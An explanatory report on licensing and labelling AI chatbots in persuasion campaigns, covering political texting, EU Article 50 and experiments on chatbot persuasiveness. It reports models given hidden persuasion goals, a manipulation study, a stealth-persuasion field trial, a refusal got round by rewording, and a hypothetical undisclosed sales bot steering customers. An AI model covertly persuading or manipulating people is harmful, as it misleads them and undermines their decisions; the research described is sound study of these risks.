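# Licensing and Labelling AI Used in Public Persuasion Campaigns

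## What an AI persuasion campaign is, and the rules that could govern it

A persuasion campaign is an organised effort by a party, public agency, company or other group to change what many people believe or do. Examples include canvassing before an election and a drive to get pensioners vaccinated against flu. Campaigners now use artificial intelligence to write messages and to hold conversations with thousands of people at the same time, by text message or in a chat window. The conversations are the newer use and are harder to regulate, because lawmakers wrote much campaign law for fixed advertisements that anybody can look at.

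Campaigns in the 2026 American elections are using AI to text voters. For Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a committee aligned with the Democrats, Defend Our Courts, hired a company called Convos. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Convos texted more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred people. The committee's candidate won easily, but that doesn't show that the texts changed anyone's vote. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a second firm, Vector Political, said that 5 to 10% of people answer, and that 10 to 20% of those go on for ten texts or more. By those figures, between one person in 200 and one in 50 gets into a long exchange. CBS News's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described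 a congressional candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who texted voters with chatbots even though he is "personally pretty against AI".

### The parts of a persuasive chatbot

An AI persuasion campaign runs on a general-purpose language model, the same kind of system that people use to draft letters. The company that develops the model and puts it on the market is the provider. The organisation that uses it, here the campaign, is the deployer. Most deployers pay for access to someone else's model rather than build their own.

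A short set of instructions can turn a model into a campaigner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published the full setup of a chatbot they built to argue with 1,500 British adults about 60 policy issues. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Two paragraphs of instructions gave it a position to argue for and the role of a canvasser who leads with unfamiliar facts and research findings and avoids emotional appeals. The instructions also included the line "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." For each new issue, the researchers changed only the position.

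The researchers kept the model's instructions on their own server, which relayed messages between the survey page and OpenAI. Participants therefore saw the instructions only if the researchers chose to show them. A real campaign could do the same. The deployer would then know the goal and the provider would know the model, but the voter would know neither. The provider keeps some control because the model can refuse requests, but this safeguard is thin. In test runs, the model refused five times out of ten to argue for a flat income tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". After the researchers softened the wording slightly, it complied all ten times.

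The same model can serve an honest campaign or a dishonest one. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal under two sets of instructions. One set told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and the other told it to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or inventing facts. The model was the same in both cases, so an inspector who examined only the model would have found no difference between them.

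Deployers usually add their own material. Convos has its clients supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The trade calls this "training", a word that covers both altering the model itself and giving it documents to consult. A vaccination chatbot in Hong Kong used the second method. For *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) wrote a database of questions and answers about the flu vaccine with help from a panel of experts and five older people. When a user asked something, the system searched the database for the most relevant entries and sent them with the question to GPT-4o, which composed the reply.

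A campaign uses personal data to decide whom to contact, and can also use them to tailor what it says to each person. The conversations produce more personal data. Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often, and campaigns use such findings to shape later messages. By contrast, only the principal investigator on Wang's team could read the chats, and the team deleted them when the project ended.

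The last part is the channel, which may be text message, web page or phone. A Republican strategist told NPR that in political texting a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies.

These conversations differ from an AI-made advertisement, which can't reply to the viewer. When Ken Paxton ran against Senator John Cornyn in the Texas Republican primary, his campaign paid for a 40-second AI-generated clip of Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, with a disclosure in small print. Every viewer saw the same clip, and Cornyn's lawyers could watch it too. Ten thousand text conversations would all be different, and the opposing side would see none of them. A chatbot can also find out why a person disagrees and respond to that reason, much as a doorstep canvasser does. As KSL pointed out, American state laws on political "deepfakes" (realistic AI-made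 images, video or voices) do not cover what a chatbot tells a voter about a candidate.

### Three examples

Three invented campaigns help show what a given rule would change. In each, the sponsor pays an outside provider for access to a general model, so the sponsor is the deployer.

A city is about to hold a referendum on charging cars a toll to enter the centre. The Yes committee gets most of its money from a company that hopes to run the toll gates. The committee texts 200,000 registered voters, using the electoral roll and a purchased file that lists which households own a car. It tells car owners about shorter queues and everyone else about cleaner air. The committee's chatbot has instructions to argue for a Yes vote, to make only true statements, and to mention the cost to commuters from the outer districts only if the voter brings it up.

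**The vaccination chatbot.** A regional health agency writes to 80,000 residents aged 65 and over whose medical records show no flu vaccination this season. The letter links to a chatbot on a web page under the agency's name. The chatbot has access to each visitor's age, vaccination history and preferred language. It answers from a database that the agency's doctors have checked, and offers to book an appointment.

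An online appliance shop has an AI sales assistant that appears in a chat window as "Emma", with no notice that it is an AI. It can see what a customer has bought before and how long she has spent looking at each price. Its instructions are to help her choose and, when two machines would suit her equally well, to recommend the one with the higher profit margin.

### The kinds of rule

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, identified disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as the four dominant proposals for regulating AI in the United States. The list for persuasion has to be longer, because disclosure comes in four versions that people often confuse, and governments can also restrict the use of personal data or ban a practice.

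| Rule | What it requires | Who usually carries the duty | When it bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-identity label | A notice that the person is talking to an AI | Provider or deployer | At the start of the conversation |
| Content label | A notice that a text, image, sound or video is wholly or partly the work of AI | Whoever pays for or publishes the item | On publication |
| Sponsor disclosure | A notice of who paid | Sponsor and publisher | On publication |
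| Intent disclosure | A notice of what the system is to persuade people of, and how | Deployer | Before the conversation |
| Targeting limit | Restraint in using personal data to choose an audience or fit a message to a person | Deployer, and firms that deliver its messages | While the campaign picks its audience |
| Audit | An examination of the system against stated criteria | Provider or deployer, sometimes with an outside examiner | Before launch, or at intervals afterwards |
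| Ban | An end to a stated practice | Provider and deployer | Mostly afterwards, once a regulator or court finds a breach |
| Registration | Notice and information to an authority, without need of its approval | Provider or deployer | Before launch or soon after |
| Licence | An authority's permission | Provider or deployer, as applicant | Before launch, and again if the authority withdraws it |

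Laws differ on who must make each disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, makes providers responsible for AI-identity labels. North Dakota and California instead require the campaign to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message. Article 50 also covers content labels by requiring the disclosure of deepfakes, and the European Commission has issued an official "AI generated" badge, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used in their experiment. US federal law does not yet regulate AI deepfakes in political advertisements, so content labels are left to the states. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), counted more than 30 states with some law on AI-generated media in political advertising, and in most of them a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it. The EU's main sponsor rule, Regulation 2024/900, requires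 a political advertisement to show who paid for it, what it cost and whom the sponsor targeted, if anyone, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Intent disclosure is so far mostly a proposal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a version that showed people the chatbot's instructions, and they want any such duty to be binding and open to audit, since a deployer could misdescribe its purpose.

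In the toll referendum, an AI-identity label would let the voter know that a machine is texting her. A content label on each message would add almost nothing to that. Sponsor disclosure would reveal the toll-gate company's involvement. Of the four labels, only intent disclosure would reveal the instruction about commuters from the outer districts. A targeting limit would apply earlier than any label and could stop the committee from using the car-ownership file at all, regardless of what the chatbot went on to say.

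Under the EU's AI Act, the company itself does some of the checks on an AI system and outside organisations known as notified bodies do others, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes. Outsiders can also do some auditing without the company's invitation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) points out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so an auditor who keeps asking it the same questions could notice when the answers turn political. Audits have no binding force, however. They "produce reports, not licenses" (*AI Deployment Authorisation*, 2026), and a system can pass one and still be used unlawfully.

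Registration and licensing both involve sending papers to an authority, but someone who registers may go ahead, while an activity that needs a licence is unlawful until the applicant has shown that it meets the standard. For this reason, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) treats licensing as a variety of prohibition. *AI Model Registries* (2024) adds that licensing costs regulators and companies more than a registry does, and depends on standards that were still immature for AI when the paper appeared. Licensing also takes time. A shop can wait a few months for a permit to run its sales assistant, but the Yes committee has to campaign before polling day.

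### Persuasion and manipulation

A ban on manipulation needs a line between manipulation and ordinary persuasion. In everyday terms, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's ability to decide, as opposed to giving her reasons. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as open about its goals and dependent on facts and arguments that the listener can examine and reject. They set both apart from coercion, which takes options away, and from nudging, which rearranges how the options appear. (The EU's legal test is narrower and turns on significant harm.)

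Subliminal advertising is the standard clear case of manipulation. If a message too brief to notice could make people buy a drink, they would be acting on something they never had the chance to consider. Such messages probably do not work that way in practice, but nearly everyone would call them manipulative if they did.

A surgeon who thinks her patient should have an operation can say that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. Both statements are true and mean the same thing, but some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses whether choosing the survival figure is manipulation. Defenders argue that she has to put it one way or the other, so choosing deliberately does no extra wrong. The reply is that a man on a packed train cannot help bumping into people, but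 he still may not use the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Philosophers have not settled which psychological mechanisms count as manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise records that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

The most important disputed case for chatbots is the selective use of true facts. The toll chatbot gives voters reasons they can weigh, but withholds one that many of them would want. Human campaigners do this every day, and few people would call a leaflet manipulative for leaving out the other side's best point. The chatbot's omission is harder to defend because a voter who asks it questions and gets prompt, knowledgeable answers may well take it for an adviser.

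### Objections to AI persuasion that tells the truth

One worry is scale, because a volunteer has one conversation at a time, while the head of Convos promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival with the stronger case, and labelling would not prevent that.

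Another complaint is that campaigns conceal their purpose, though this applies to some much more than others. Anyone who opens the health agency's page can guess what the agency wants. Emma's customer knows that shops like to sell things, but she has no reason to suspect that when products suit her equally well, the advice favours the one with the higher profit margin. Unequal knowledge makes the concealment worse. The toll chatbot has a record of the voter's car and more research on road pricing than she could match, while all she has on the chatbot is a phone number. "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that," a woman in Cleveland told NPR about her campaign texts.

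Some people object to campaigns using a machine instead of a person to contact people. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a planned campaign contact, varying whether a human or a chatbot would make it and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Respondents rated the chatbot worse than the human on five of six measures in both countries, including acceptability and trust in the organisation behind it. They also gave worse ratings when the aim was openly to persuade, on five measures in the United States and all six in Britain. The researchers suggest that people can hold a human canvasser to account, at least in principle, but not a machine. This explanation fits the results, but the study does not prove it, and respondents were judging a description rather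 than a conversation they had taken part in.

Others regard all of this as ordinary speech. Convos's founders present their product as a service to voters, who can text it any question at any hour. The more serious argument concerns the listener's rights. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that a government must justify restricting speech that people want to hear, even if the speaker has no rights of its own. Sunstein draws on a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that refusing a visa to a Belgian Marxist affected the rights of the Americans who had hoped to listen to him. A voter who wants to question the toll chatbot is in a similar position.

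That argument is much stronger against silencing the chatbot than against labelling it, since a voter who learns who is paying can still hear everything she wanted to hear. Brown notes that a right to information might even oblige governments to make chatbots present opposing views. The philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert, whom he also discusses, oppose compulsory labels on AI-made political content for a different reason. The more such labels make people doubt a message, the more officials gain by hunting for AI in messages they dislike. A mayor who opposed the toll, for example, would have good reason to check the Yes committee's texts first.

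## What makes a chatbot persuasive

The value of these rules depends partly on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Experiments so far give little support to the idea that its persuasive power comes mainly from personal data, or that it comes from the size of the model. A limit on targeting would remove most of that power if personal data were the main source, while regulators could concentrate on the few companies that can afford to build the largest models if size were the source.

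The biggest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten exchanges with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 10 points means that people who talked to the chatbot ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its side than they otherwise would have. The leading models of early 2025 mostly had effects of 8 to 12 points.

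The researchers also varied the chatbot, to learn which of its features mattered.

| Change | Starting point | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message by the same model | 6.1 to 6.9 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | Average across 17 models | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
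| The same method, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect does not depend on conversation. Reading a short message written by GPT-4o moved people's views about two-thirds as far as chatting with the same model.

### Size and training

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same chat training. Size made no reliable difference among commercial models, which companies train further in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably trained with about five times as much computing power. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, although the two differed only in the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The researchers estimated that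 a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making chatbots better at changing political opinions, which OpenAI was presumably not trying to do with GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate the most successful conversations from their first experiment had almost no effect. For the second method, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, according to the preprint. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

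This is a problem for any rule that applies only to models above a certain size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the study's estimates, training GPT-4o took nearly four times that number, and training the small Llama took about a thirteenth of it. A regulator who relied on the threshold would have monitored GPT-4o but not the small Llama, although the two were equally persuasive.

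However, the scorer that selected the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so a campaigner copying the method would have needed either OpenAI's service or an open substitute for it. The result shows that a small model can generate highly persuasive replies, but it does not yet show that someone with a laptop and no outside help can identify them.

### Facts, true and false

The model was most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that human campaigners regard highly, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing is a long, sympathetic exchange about personal experience. The researchers warn that these techniques may work better when people use them.

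Researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations to see why facts helped. Strategies that used more claims were more persuasive, by roughly 0.3 points per extra claim. This is a correlation across strategies, which may also differ in ways other than the number of claims they use.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some of the same researchers later came closer to a direct test by slowing the AI down. They first matched newer models against 56 top competitive debaters, each at least a semifinalist at a major international championship. The AI won by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then held the AI to human length and speed. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who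 had spent eight hours practising against it.

The restriction lowered the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, about ten times what personal data had added in the *Science* study. Capping the length and speed of a campaign chatbot's replies might therefore make it far less persuasive than keeping voters' details out of its instructions would. It would also annoy voters who wanted a full answer to a real question.

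Instructions to rely on facts affect newer models differently. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the same fact-heavy instructions as the *Science* study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the number of people supporting its side by 20 in every hundred with the instructions and 17 without them. For GPT-5, the increase was 11 with them and 20 without. When another model rated the conversations, the researchers found no detectable link between citing sources or numbers and changing minds. Urging people to do something concrete, such as calling a representative, had the strongest link, but this is weak evidence because chatbots may mostly urge action when people are already being persuaded. The GPT-5 result is stronger evidence because it comes from random assignment. Auditors therefore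 cannot judge how persuasive a campaign chatbot is from its instructions alone. They have to test the instructions on the model the campaign will use.

Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Fact-checkers and a model with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in the *Science* study as accurate. With the fact-heavy instructions, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining every effective feature would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1, but that nearly a third of its claims would be inaccurate.

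False claims do not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. It is more likely that persuasive models make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce many. A duty to be accurate should therefore make an honest campaign only slightly less persuasive, provided it can find true claims to replace the false ones.

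Voters will not enforce such a duty themselves. In the contest with the debaters, whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A campaign also cannot rely on instructions like the toll committee's, which tell its chatbot to be truthful. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), observed that chatbots in another experiment spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

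### Personal data

Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual voter, which many people fear, added little to its persuasiveness in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tried putting a person's opinion and her reasons for it into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with such information, and giving the same information to the scorer. The training data also covered age, gender, party and other details. The average gain was 0.43 points, and none of the three methods added more than one point. Without personal data, the chatbots would have kept about 95% of their effect.

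The best-known evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The study put 900 people into short online debates against a human or GPT-4, and half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance.

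The gap between GPT-4's results with and without personal data may not be due to the personal data. The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 did better with it, but the calculation was wrong. *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the difference is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07), and the researchers write that they "cannot conclusively establish" an advantage from this comparison alone. Their best estimate is still large, at 49% higher odds with personal data, but the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 128%.

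The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The debates included only 50 conversations for each combination of opponent, data and topic, too few to tell a small advantage from a large one, while the *Science* study could measure a gain of less than half a point.

The set-ups also differed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room, a chatbot has to choose its argument carefully, and knowing about the listener may help. A chatbot that can produce 25 claims will probably include something that matters to the listener anyway. Listeners also tend to say what bothers them in an open conversation, so even a chatbot that starts with no information about them can soon tailor its arguments. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

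Earlier work was also divided. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction clearly improved on a generic message. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that people gave higher ratings to messages that matched their political outlook and were willing to donate about $2 more in every $100 to politicians who used them.

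Most of these experiments took their personal data from a questionnaire. An assistant that remembers months of someone's conversations has far richer information about them, so *Tailored to you* (2026) treats the two kinds of personalisation separately. The small gains from questionnaire data do not show how much memory could add.

A limit on personal data would also affect whom a campaign contacts. These studies leave that out, though it may matter more than the wording. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already did. A campaign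 that knows who its supporters are can send them reminders and send arguments to everyone else. Without its car-ownership file, the toll committee would find this sorting harder, even if its chatbot argued just as well.

### From opinions to votes

The petition experiments also showed that the chatbots best at changing opinions were not the best at getting signatures. Telling a chatbot to supply facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points.

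In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month as the British study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

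The toll referendum is closer to a fourth experiment by the same team, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic substances. That test had only 500 participants but produced the largest shift of all, Scientific American reported. Few people have a party loyalty or a long-held opinion on such a question.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. After talking to the Harris chatbot, about two more people in every hundred chose Harris. In Canada, seven more in every hundred chose the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, after talking to his chatbot. When the researchers barred that chatbot from using facts, the gain fell to between two and three in every hundred, consistent with the British finding about information. In Poland, withholding personal data from the chatbots made no detectable difference to people's choice of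 candidate, but one candidate's chatbot then did less to make his own supporters more likely to vote.

Most of the change fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the *Science* study had kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Even a small change that lasts most of a year is unusual for a conversation of about 14 minutes, and it makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the effect fades, a campaign would do best to hold the conversation shortly before polling day.

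### Paid listeners

The main objection to all these figures is that the researchers paid people to take part. A voter at home can ignore the text, and most do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they needed only two to earn the fee. This shows that people may find a political conversation interesting once they have started it, but not that they would start one without being paid. The researchers themselves call this problem a critical bottleneck.

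In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and invited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. They e-mailed 4.97 million people and enrolled 4,423, or about one in 1,100. After a month of normal use, the assistant began arguing with some participants about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The researchers had instructed it to take the side each person opposed and to raise the subject only where it came up naturally.

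Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could have been chance. Among other participants, a single openly persuasive chat about the policy at the end of the study changed support by 21 percentage points. On a broader measure of opinion, the hidden persuasion had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open chat's.

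Part of the problem was that the subject often did not come up. Four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Those who did see it shifted their views only about a fifth as much as people in the open chat, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Some of them also noticed the persuasion. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers also cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, only about one in 200 American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting.

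These results are reassuring about the risk of a provider secretly biasing a popular assistant. They are less relevant to the toll committee, which contacts voters itself and raises the subject immediately; its difficulty is getting people to reply.

### The toll referendum in numbers

The committee texts 200,000 voters. At the reply rates that the texting firm Vector Political gave NPR, it could expect between 1,000 and 4,000 long conversations. If 4,000 people each moved 10 points towards Yes, the average shift across all 200,000 would be 0.2 points.

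The three cases below show the effect in votes. They assume that conversations win over two in every 100 people, as with Harris; seven, as with Poilievre; or 20, roughly the figure from the open chat about basic income.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who reply | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of those who continue for ten texts or more | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Long conversations | 1,000 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
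| New Yes votes per 100 conversations | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| New Yes votes | 20 | about 160 | 800 |

All three cases assume that everyone the chatbot wins over goes on to vote, and that people who answer a text respond like people whom researchers pay to chat. The second assumption could be wrong in either direction, because someone who argues with a campaign for ten texts may already have firm views, or may be undecided and looking for help. The calculation also leaves out short exchanges, which probably have some effect. If the conversations took place a month before the vote and the effect faded as it did in the British study, the generous case would fall from 800 votes to about 320.

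Eight hundred votes could still decide a close referendum, since every voter who switches from No to Yes changes the margin by two. But the committee might do better with a plain, well-written message of 200 words. If a tenth of the 200,000 voters read it, it would reach 20,000 people, five times the largest number of long conversations. In the British study, such a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a chat.

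By the same rough calculation, banning personal data from the chatbot's instructions would remove about 5% of its effect, or 40 of the 800 votes. Halving the number of people the committee may text would remove 400 votes.

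## The EU's AI label for chatbots, and the experiments that tested it

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's newest rule for chatbots, has required their makers to let people know that they are talking to an AI. It also requires marks or labels on some AI-made text, images, sound and video. The idea is that people who know what they are dealing with can decide how far to trust it. The rule does not restrict whom a campaign contacts or what it argues. In an experiment held the week before the rule took effect, telling people they were talking to an AI made no practical difference to how much a chatbot changed their minds, but telling them what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect.

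### What Article 50 requires

Four of the article's duties matter to campaigns. (A fifth covers systems that read people's emotions, or sort people into groups, from their faces, voices or other bodily data.)

| Duty | Who carries it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Let people know that they are talking to an AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can recognise it | Provider | Spell-checking and other minor edits |
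| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Purely personal use; a lighter label for evident satire, art or fiction |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility |

The article is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission wrote them to help regulators enforce the article consistently.

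A provider may leave out the chatbot notice if the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a test from consumer law. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It requires that almost no doubt remain that the system is an AI, and a provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including children or elderly people, can use the system. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional programmers but not a help-desk chatbot on a public website, since people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

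The notice has to appear by the first interaction, in words that people will see and understand. "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough. The word "assistant" alone is too vague, and a line in the terms and conditions is too easy to miss. One prominent notice is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with elderly people. The provider must also make sure the chatbot answers truthfully when asked whether it is an AI.

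The marking duty requires providers to build a mark into what their systems generate, meant for software rather than readers, and to make available a tool that can detect it. The mark may be a watermark or data attached to a file. In text, a watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, but they had no extra time for the chatbot notice.

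Under the law, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission takes "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented commuter counts. People must be able to see or hear the label without a special tool. An evidently satirical clip still needs a label, but the label can be less obtrusive. The clip of Senator Cornyn dancing might fall into this category. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them, but a campaign is responsible for what its volunteers make on its behalf.

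AI-written text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public about something of public interest, such as politics or health. Even then, it doesn't need one if a person with relevant knowledge reviews the text and a named person or organisation takes responsibility for publishing it. The review must check the substance and the facts, not just the grammar. The exemption no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor approves the text.

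To mark and label content, companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show in their own way that they comply. Deployers who sign agree to use the Commission's icon or an equivalent, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

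The European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the providers' section. Signatories of the deployers' section include newspapers, advertising agencies, Lufthansa and a county council, but no political party. The code does not cover the chatbot notice, the duty that matters most to a campaign like the toll committee's.

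A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority.

### The toll chatbot under Article 50

Suppose the city holding the toll referendum is in the EU. The committee's chatbot contacts 200,000 registered voters, many of them elderly, so the exception for obvious cases does not apply. Voters must be told at the start that they are texting with an AI.

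Article 50 applies to AI systems and not directly to the models inside them, so a company that sells only access to a model has no duty to notify people that they are talking to an AI, although the European Commission encourages it to help. If the committee buys a finished texting service, the vendor is the provider and has to build in the notice. If the committee has a chatbot developed for it and runs it under its own name, the committee is both the provider and the deployer.

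If a member of staff sent the first text, the notice would be due when the AI took over. The committee could avoid the notice by having staff check and send every reply, because the Commission exempts AI drafts if the people who properly review and send them are the voter's main contact. Having staff available to step in if something goes wrong is not enough. Reviewing several thousand long conversations message by message would use up much of the labour the chatbot was supposed to save.

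Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks for somebody, has to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission's examples include managing correspondence and negotiating contracts. If a court or regulator treated the toll chatbot as an agent, it would have to name the Yes committee, but not the toll-gate company that provides most of the money. Naming the company is a matter for the EU's separate rules on political advertising.

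Most of the committee's other writing would need no visible label. The chatbot's replies are private correspondence rather than published text. A web page about air quality counts as published, but it would need no label once a knowledgeable staff member had checked the facts and the committee had taken responsibility for the page. An AI-generated film of happy commuters in a traffic-free centre would need a label if it looked real.

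The voter would therefore know that she was texting with an AI, and perhaps whose it was, but not how the committee had chosen its message to her or what instructions the chatbot had.

### Testing the notice on a persuasive chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effects of the notice and of supplying the missing information. Their British participants rated a policy before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and gave the chatbot no information about a person's group, so its behaviour could not depend on the notice.

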